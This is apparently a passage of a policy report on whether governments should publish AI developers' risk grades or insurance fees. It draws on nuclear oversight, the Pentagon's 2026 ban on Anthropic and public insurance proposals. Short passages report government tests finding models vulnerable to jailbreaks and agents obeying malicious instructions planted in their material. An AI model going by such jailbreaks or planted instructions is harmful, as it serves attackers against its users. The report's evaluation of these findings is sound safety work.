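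The older test still applied when the government compelled a company to hand over information. In 2019 the Supreme Court removed most of the difference between compelled and voluntary submissions in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, and that the owner need not show substantial competitive harm. A 2016 amendment to the Act favors disclosure. To withhold information, an agency must now reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

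### Peach Bottom and the limits of private pressure

Political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could ruin the others. Rees and later writers treat the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the case that proved INPO's power. The National Commission recounts the sequence of events, drawing on Rees's book.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. When the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, INPO arranged more inspections and meetings and sent letters describing its concerns. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, partly in response to those concerns. Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, but a panel of industry executives assembled by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. Several of the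 company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The executives from other utilities on the industry panel could say with authority that the company's leaders were the problem, which was difficult for the NRC even though it could close a plant. They had good reason to say it, since an accident at Peach Bottom would have hurt them too.

But INPO had privately pressed the company for more than two years before the NRC acted, and the plant kept running. The executives left only after a public shutdown had made the problem expensive and impossible to hide. Publishing a grade of 4 in 1985 might have brought in state regulators and investors sooner, but it might also have led workers at other plants to tell INPO less. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for secret peer pressure backed by a regulator than for secret peer pressure alone.

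### The regulator's public colors

The NRC once published broader judgments. From 1980 it scored each plant from 1 to 3 in areas such as operations and maintenance. From 1986 its senior managers also kept a public "watch list" of plants that worried them. Critics complained that the scores and the list were subjective, slow, and not clearly connected to accident risk. The NRC suspended the scores in 1998 and introduced the present system for all plants in 2000.

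Inspectors now give each significant finding a color. For many findings, the color depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

In an invented example, a broken pump raises the chance of core damage from 20 to 50 in a million per year, and the plant takes three months to notice. The added risk is 30 in a million per year for a quarter of a year, or 7.5 in a million, so the finding is white. The NRC also assigns colors to statistics such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and it inspects a plant more heavily as its results get worse. Anyone can look up a plant's colors, although the NRC withholds details of security weaknesses.

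The old scores were closer to a CAMELS rating, because they summed up what officials thought of a plant. A color is easier to defend in public, because the NRC can show the calculation behind it. Kleymenova and Tomy found a similar change after 1989, when bank supervisors began to rely more on evidence that outsiders could see.

INPO's secret grades separate good plants from excellent ones better than the NRC's public findings do. Most of the NRC's findings are green, so most plants look alike to the public, while INPO's grades of 1 and 2 divide those same plants into two large groups. An insurer that wants to charge careful owners less needs that distinction. The NRC also relies on operating data that INPO collects.

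### What both systems missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose public color ratings had all been green, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure.

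The NRC had suspected cracks at the plant and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February. The owner had also given the NRC inaccurate information about the condition of the lid. Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. The plant stayed shut for two years.

INPO's inspectors did not prevent the damage either. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, and in 2004 it issued principles for a stronger safety culture. Because INPO doesn't publish its grades, outsiders can't check whether it had rated the plant lower than the NRC had, or whether NEIL had charged it more. The NRC's public rating was as wrong as Silicon Valley Bank's secret 2, but everyone could see the error and ask the NRC to explain it.

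A rating, published or not, can miss a danger because inspectors looked in the wrong place. Earlier, in the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operators' mistakes at the same plant disabled the system that supplied water to its steam generators. According to GAO, the NRC had identified a potential problem with the system in 1979 but gave the owner time to study alternatives to a new pump. One of the NRC's special teams also inspected the plant in the summer of 1984, but it concentrated on how managers ran the plant and did not prevent the failures. The NRC then began detailed inspections of the equipment itself.

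American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. The National Commission gave INPO part of the credit, citing fewer emergency shutdowns. But federal rules changed at the same time, and owners learned from experience. Nearly every American reactor has been under both INPO and federal oversight, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed, and harder still to isolate the effect of the insurance discount.

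### How far the precedent fits AI

Some proposals for insuring AI companies refer to nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that the law should encourage a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophe. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the company did not fund the paper. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility of a mutual and lists commercial nuclear power among the technologies that insurance enabled.

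The AI industry resembles the nuclear industry in several ways. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and the losses that would most worry an insurer are rare and extreme. An accident at one company could also damage them all. Trout calls this an "AI Three Mile Island" and treats the industry's shared reputation as a problem that insurance might help with. If the members of a mutual insurer had to pay for one another's disasters, they would have a financial reason to inspect one another.

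But INPO's inspectors have decades of experience with a small number of reactor designs. They know what a well-run plant looks like, so they can grade one even though serious accidents are too rare to yield useful statistics. AI developers have no comparable record, and their products change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI system can complete alone is doubling about every four months. These researchers want insurers to set prices partly by testing the systems, much as INPO watches operators in simulated emergencies, but it is hard to know which test results predict a catastrophe.

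Competition is another obstacle. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could lend it their engineers without helping a rival. The National Commission warned that oil companies might reject such inspections for fear of exposing trade secrets and breaking competition law. AI developers would have at least as much reason to object to a competitor's engineers examining an unreleased model. An inspection body could rely on permanent staff instead, but it would have to match AI companies' salaries to recruit them, as INPO does with salaries in the nuclear industry.

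Secrecy would also be harder to keep with so few companies. INPO removes a plant's name before it shares a lesson with the industry, and dozens of plants might fit the description. With five developers, readers could often guess which one had the problem. If the inspectors congratulated the best two at a dinner, everyone would know that the other three had rated lower.

NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants. Other insurers cover harm to the public, and in 1991 they did not receive INPO's reports. A reactor accident usually destroys very valuable property belonging to the reactor's owner. But an AI developer could cause a disaster for strangers and still have its computers and model intact, so it would have less to lose than a reactor's owner unless the law made it pay for the harm.

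## Governments that have publicly singled out AI developers

No government yet charges AI developers insurance premiums that vary with risk, so nobody has seen how customers or investors would react to such premiums. The nearest evidence comes from other public judgments. In 2026 the United States twice restricted the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union have also published, or promised to publish, information about particular models without banning anyone from using them.

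### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, then signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon complied because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

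In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

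The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed about an hour later with a post of his own, and the following week he sent Anthropic formal notices under two procurement laws. The four measures differ in reach, and courts have treated them differently:

| Measure | What it covered | Position in November 2026 |
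|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency's use of Anthropic's products | A California judge ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | All business between Anthropic and military contractors, even for civilian work | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Notice under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Supplies for national security systems | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Notice under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | A Washington appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

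### Security or politics

Congress wrote the first of those two laws in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, argued for applying it to Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the posts. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also objected to the company's contract terms, claimed that it wanted a role in approving operations, and complained that it was hostile in the press.

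In the lawsuit, the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. That left its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

Judge Rita Lin concluded on August 27 that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment. She pointed to their continued dealings with the company after calling it a threat. On March 4, two days after his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

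Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over some lawful uses. This uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin allowed the Pentagon to do, but a weaker ground for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in non-military work.

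The appeals court in Washington considered only the narrower notice under the second law, and on September 25 it sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The majority also said it was not disputing Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly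 and openly.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

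The majority in the Washington ruling supported its decision with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. A developer that reads the opinion might conclude it is safer to tell officials less about what its model will refuse to do.

### When a label gives a company rights

Lin also considered when an official label entitles a company to a hearing. American courts use a test called "stigma-plus", under which the government must normally have both damaged the company's reputation and taken away something it was legally entitled to, such as the right to compete for contracts.

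The leading case, from 1971, concerned a law that let officials post the names of people they considered excessive drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them liquor. The Supreme Court held that the posting, together with the ban, gave those people a right to due process. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the same test to Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts, so the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it.

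Lin held that Anthropic had the same right and that nothing urgent justified ignoring it. The September majority disagreed about the other notice. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority reasoned that any missing procedure was harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. A developer that objected to a published risk category would therefore have an uncertain claim, especially if the category harmed only its finances and reputation.

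### What customers, partners and investors did

The effect on the government's own purchases is the best documented, because the court record includes the agencies' emails and announcements. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude on the day of Trump's post. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

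Evidence about private customers comes mainly from Anthropic's executives, in sworn statements that the government did not rebut. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the ban, and many feared being associated with the company. Investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms told military contractors it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

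Trade associations for government contractors told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their brief is advocacy as well as evidence, since they had members to protect and feared similar treatment. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporters in the Washington case, including several investment firms and foundations, and employees of OpenAI and Google who signed in a personal capacity.

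Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal message that leaked the following week, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". This was a competitor's opinion, written on a very bad day for his company, and is not evidence of how well the safeguards work.

The largest figures are forecasts. Anthropic told Lin that if the full ban took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) also described the billions as a potential loss. The full ban lasted only 34 days, because Lin ordered its suspension on March 26 and her order took effect a week later. Lin's injunction (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers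 by ordinary lawful means.

The appeals court gave less weight to the potential harm. In April it refused to suspend the narrower notice while it heard the case, describing the financial risk to one company as "relatively contained". But it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and sped up the case for that reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

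Even the documented losses don't measure stigma, because Hegseth had told contractors they would lose the military as a customer if they kept Anthropic as a supplier, so even a contractor that considered Claude safe had reason to drop it. A published insurance premium would carry no such threat, so customers would probably react less strongly to it than contractors did to the ban.

### What the revenue figures can show

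Anthropic's reported run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to over $30 billion in April. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that earns $2.5 billion in a month has a run rate of $30 billion, even if it earned much less over the previous 12 months.

The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the label had not stigmatized it. But the figures don't show what the company would have earned without the ban. Both of these invented cases fit them:

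| | Run rate in April | Run rate without the ban | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors left and few others joined | $30 billion | $33 billion | Loss of $3 billion a year |
| Publicity attracted more customers than the ban drove away | $30 billion | $29 billion | Gain of $1 billion a year |

Researchers who study banks can often separate the two cases with comparison groups or event studies. These methods are hard to apply to Anthropic because it had no listed shares when the ban began and only a few companies resemble it. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that a loss of several percent could go unnoticed in total revenue. The Pentagon agreement, for instance, was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of February's run rate.

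A run rate can also miss upcoming losses, because customers under contract may keep paying for months after they decide to leave. Lin gave the growth little weight because most of it came after she had suspended the ban.

Her reason is limited, though, because she had no power over the second notice, which remained in force while revenue more than doubled. The figures are therefore some evidence that a company growing this fast can survive exclusion from Pentagon work. They are very little evidence of what would have happened if every military contractor had also had to stop using Claude for civilian work, which is what customers feared in March.

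### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in Ranasinghe's *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. It could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

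The order was an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. It was reportedly issued over concerns about what the models could do in matters of security. Unlike the Pentagon's label, it concerned two products rather than the character of the company.

The Commerce Department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had first added safeguards, the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

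Anthropic's direct loss was probably modest for a company of its size. At April's run rate, it earned about $82 million a day from all its products, or $1.6 billion in 19 days. The two suspended models brought in only part of that, and some customers would have switched temporarily to an older Claude model. Others may have moved to a competitor and stayed there.

The order also worried people who had never been Anthropic customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Any American developer with a sufficiently capable model could receive a similar order, so customers learned at least as much about the government as about Anthropic from the suspension.

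Officials' judgment that a model is too capable for foreigners is an ambiguous signal about the model. It may be dangerous, but it is presumably also very good. The list of systemically important banks is a similarly mixed signal to lenders.

Neither restriction seems to have ended Anthropic's cooperation with officials. After the February ban, it briefed several agencies on Mythos before releasing the model outside the company and gave government partners access. In June it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute. The company had strong reasons to cooperate, since the same government could restrict its next model, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer with less at stake would behave.

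### British tests, first anonymous and then named

Governments send a different kind of signal when they test models and publish the results. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported on five large language models, which it identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The results pointed to an industry-wide problem, but customers could not use them to choose a safer supplier.

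The British institute soon stopped using colors in place of model names. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. As of 2026, the British institute names the models it tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving the testers access after being named. Both had signed access agreements with the American institute in August 2024, a few months before the first named results, and both were still working with the two institutes in 2025. This is the most direct evidence from AI on the argument about candor, and it suggests that naming alone did not drive these developers away.

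This is a mild test, however, because the institutes describe what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but don't grade the company or tell anyone to avoid it. They also share findings with a developer before publishing them. Access is largely voluntary, so the testers have a reason to avoid embarrassing a company if they want to test its next model. By contrast, bank examiners can demand a bank's records regardless of what they have written about it before.

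### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published tests comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

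These safety findings matter to anyone choosing a model. But the center also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. His department also promotes American technology abroad. Even if the measurements are accurate, it is unclear whether the center would have publicized an equally poor result from an American company.

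The two groups of developers also had different power over the testers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the center could download the models and run them on its own computers, and DeepSeek could not withdraw access. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so a harsh report on one of them could make the next test harder to arrange. Evaluators who depend on voluntary access therefore risk less when they harshly criticize developers whose help they don't need.

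For the same reason, the DeepSeek report can't show whether publicity makes developers less cooperative. The report's effect on customers is also hard to isolate. People can copy published weights and run them privately, and many governments and companies had already restricted DeepSeek over privacy and national security concerns.

### The European list

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The duty took effect in August 2025. The Commission does not seem to have published a list by early 2026, so there was no reaction to study.

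The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that lead to systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common approximation for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. One with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

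Like the score behind a large bank's capital surcharge, a place on this list would mainly reflect how much harm the product could do. It would show little about whether the developer is careful. A careful company and a reckless one that trained models of the same size would normally both be on it. Customers might treat the list as a directory of the most capable models.

The Commission's published list of companies that signed its voluntary code of practice for such models is more revealing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta should have felt pressure to sign if silence always counted as bad news, but it could give a public reason unrelated to the safety of its models, and customers had no simple way to tell whether that was the real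 one.

### Private grades

Private groups already do what no government has done, which is to grade AI developers on safety. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. It collects evidence on each company and asks a panel of outside experts to grade it from A to F. These were the overall grades in its two editions of 2025:

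| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D− |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

The institute also sends each company a questionnaire, and some don't answer. Those companies give up the chance to get credit for precautions they haven't published, so a poor grade may partly reflect secrecy. Publishing the grades gives companies a reason to disclose more, but also to announce policies that graders can count. The panel has no legal power to inspect a company to check whether it follows those policies.

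Some grades rose between the two editions, but the panel and some of the measures changed too, so the companies may not have become safer. Large numbers of people still used models from developers graded D or F. Customers could dismiss the grade as the opinion of a campaign group with no access to the company's records. The same grade would be harder to dismiss if it came from a government that had inspected the company and would have to pay for its disasters.

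## Public insurance for AI developers: what openly different fees would reveal

If a government insured AI developers against catastrophe and charged them by risk, each fee would show how dangerous the government considered that developer. No government has tried this, but researchers have drawn up several plans, and by late 2026 a shortage of private insurance had made them more pressing.

### The shortage of private insurance

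Private insurance covers only a small part of what a leading developer might owe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic has agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, in a single settlement. Specialist policies for AI risks pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

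Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specializing in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of billions. These insurers sell coverage, so they have reason to stress the danger. But Anthropic also warned investors, in its prospectus before it listed its shares in November 2026, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

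Insurers are also removing coverage for AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Some people in the industry now want a public backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare one but wait for better data on losses before setting the terms. CSIS also wants the law to define an AI catastrophe in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a 2017 cyberattack, which did Merck about $1.4 billion of damage, was an act of war and therefore excluded from its policies.

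The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. They expect a private insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That is plausible for a chatbot's bad advice or a faulty invoice, but less so for a disaster that costs more than insurers can pay.

### The proposals

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed the plan that most resembles deposit insurance. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the developer's algorithms are. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

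Developers know the most about their own models, but they also want low fees. Trout would therefore survey mostly independent experts, and he suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

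$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of experts who gave the answer}}{\text{share the group predicted}}\right)$$

Suppose 30 percent of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, and the group predicted that only 20 percent would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70 percent gave and the group expected from 80 percent, scores about −0.13. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. An expert can therefore expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicted, provided most of the others are honest too.

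Trout does not say whether the public would see a developer's fee. Publishing it could weaken his survey. He would forbid developers to poll experts shortly before the survey, because the scoring works only if respondents rely on their own knowledge. A published fee would resemble a recent poll result, so experts might start from last year's figure. Publication would also give experts who work for a rival more reason to exaggerate, since a high fee would damage a competitor's reputation as well as its profits. Both effects are inferences, because nobody has run such a survey.

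Part of the revenue would pay for safety research. The government would add more to a project when more developers supported it. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project that raised $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that raised $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. In his summary of the plan, he stresses incentives and information but does not specify who would see a developer's premium.

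Trout and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, modeled on insurance for American nuclear power. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a reactor accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, which would be about $6.5 billion in a $20 billion accident. In return for backing AI developers, the government could demand security measures, more openness and a contribution to premiums.

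Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government share summary scores from classified tests with insurers. Such tests might measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, which no private evaluator could safely check. In their chapter on catastrophes, they leave open whether anyone besides the insurer would learn the score. If an insurer raised a developer's premium soon after receiving a score, the increase would give outsiders a clue to the result. Even without the technical findings, a foreign intelligence service might learn which model was worth stealing.

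*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes the most open plan. Investors would buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but use the investors' money to cover losses if a specified disaster occurs. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay investors more. The proposal describes public disclosure of risk measures as a benefit because it would let investors judge the risk for themselves.

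AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of its cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they would get roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most half of one percent of a $100 billion disaster. Trout and colleagues also doubt that investors could price these bonds without expensive inspections. The bonds might reveal something about developers' relative safety, but they would not replace a public backstop.

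### Working out a developer's rate

Suppose the government insures five developers and collects $1 billion a year. One of them accounts for 20 percent of the computing power that the fees are based on, and its annual report shows a fee of $400 million. Anyone can then compare its share of the fees with its share of the computing power:

$$\frac{400/1{,}000}{0.20} = 2$$

The developer pays twice the average rate. Its four rivals together pay $600 million for 80 percent of the computing power, which works out to 0.75 times the average rate, so the developer's rate is about 2.7 times theirs.

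An outsider would know the share of computing power only roughly, but the conclusion survives a fairly large error:

| Developer's true share of computing power | Its rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 1.6 times |
| 40% | Equal |

A larger error could come from Trout's adjustment for efficient algorithms. If this developer's algorithms are twice as efficient as everyone else's, its 20 units of computing count as 40 out of a new total of 120, or a third. Its rate is then only 1.2 times the average. Analysts can estimate the number of chips a company uses much more easily than the efficiency of its algorithms.

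Listed developers already publish some of the figures an analyst would need. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports two of Anthropic's contracts for computing power, one with Amazon for at least $110 billion over ten years and another with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion. Only training would count toward Trout's fee, and these figures don't show how much of the capacity goes to training rather than serving customers.

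### Keeping a fee out of the accounts

A listed company generally has to tell investors about costs large enough to matter to them. A fee of $400 million a year comes to $100 million a quarter, which would be only 0.6 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, using figures from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But it would be about 10 percent of the company's second-quarter operating profit, and investors would probably expect an explanation.

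Alphabet, which owns Google, could hide the same fee more easily. The fee would be a tenth of one percent of its 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, and could be included in a broader line of costs. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. So without a common rule, the public would learn most about listed developers whose main business is AI, regardless of how safe they are.

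Congress could forbid developers to disclose their fees, as Canada does with banks' premium categories. With so few payers, the ban would need to cover all of them. If the four developers with lower fees in the example could publish them, readers could subtract their combined $600 million from the $1 billion total to find what the fifth paid. The government could prevent this by hiding the total as well, but then taxpayers couldn't tell whether the program charged enough for the risk they were taking.

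A secret fee would also probably leak. A developer's finance staff, auditors, large shareholders and lenders would all have reason to know it, and a journalist would need only one of them to talk. A secrecy rule might keep the reasons for a fee confidential for years, but probably not the amount.

### What a high fee would mean

Even an accurate estimate of a developer's rate would be hard to interpret. An insurer's expected loss is the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the insurer would have to pay. Two invented developers could owe the same fee for very different reasons:

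| | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Loss the government would cover | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 in 250 | $100 billion | $400 million |
| Developer B | 1 in 1,000 | $400 billion | $400 million |

Developer A is four times as likely to cause a disaster. Developer B may be more careful but have a more capable model, or one that more hospitals and power companies depend on. A customer who sees only the fee can't tell the two developers apart.

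A developer's rate can also be higher just because it trains larger models. Suppose every developer is equally careful, but the government thinks that very large models are disproportionately dangerous, so it makes the fee rise with the square of a training run's size. One developer trains a single model with 20 units of computing power. The others use 80 units between them, in four runs of 10 units and eight runs of 5. The squares come to 400 for the first developer and 600 for the rest, so the first owes $400 million of the $1 billion and pays twice the average rate per unit.

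Some readers would take a high fee as a sign that a developer's models are powerful, just as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models suggested that those models were. A company that wants the most capable model might therefore look for the developer that worries officials most.

A large fee might also reassure lenders, because it would suggest that the government had promised to pay a large amount for disasters that could otherwise bankrupt the developer. Lenders to the biggest banks may interpret a capital surcharge in the same way. But the insurance would protect lenders very little if the program compensated victims and then recovered the money from the developer.

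The government could reduce the confusion by publishing separate estimates of how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe and how much damage it could do. These would be more informative than a fee, but also more harmful to a developer with a high estimated likelihood of catastrophe.

### Who might react

No one has yet seen AI developers charged openly different insurance fees, so any forecast of how customers and investors would react is an inference from banks, nuclear plants and the few public judgments of AI developers.

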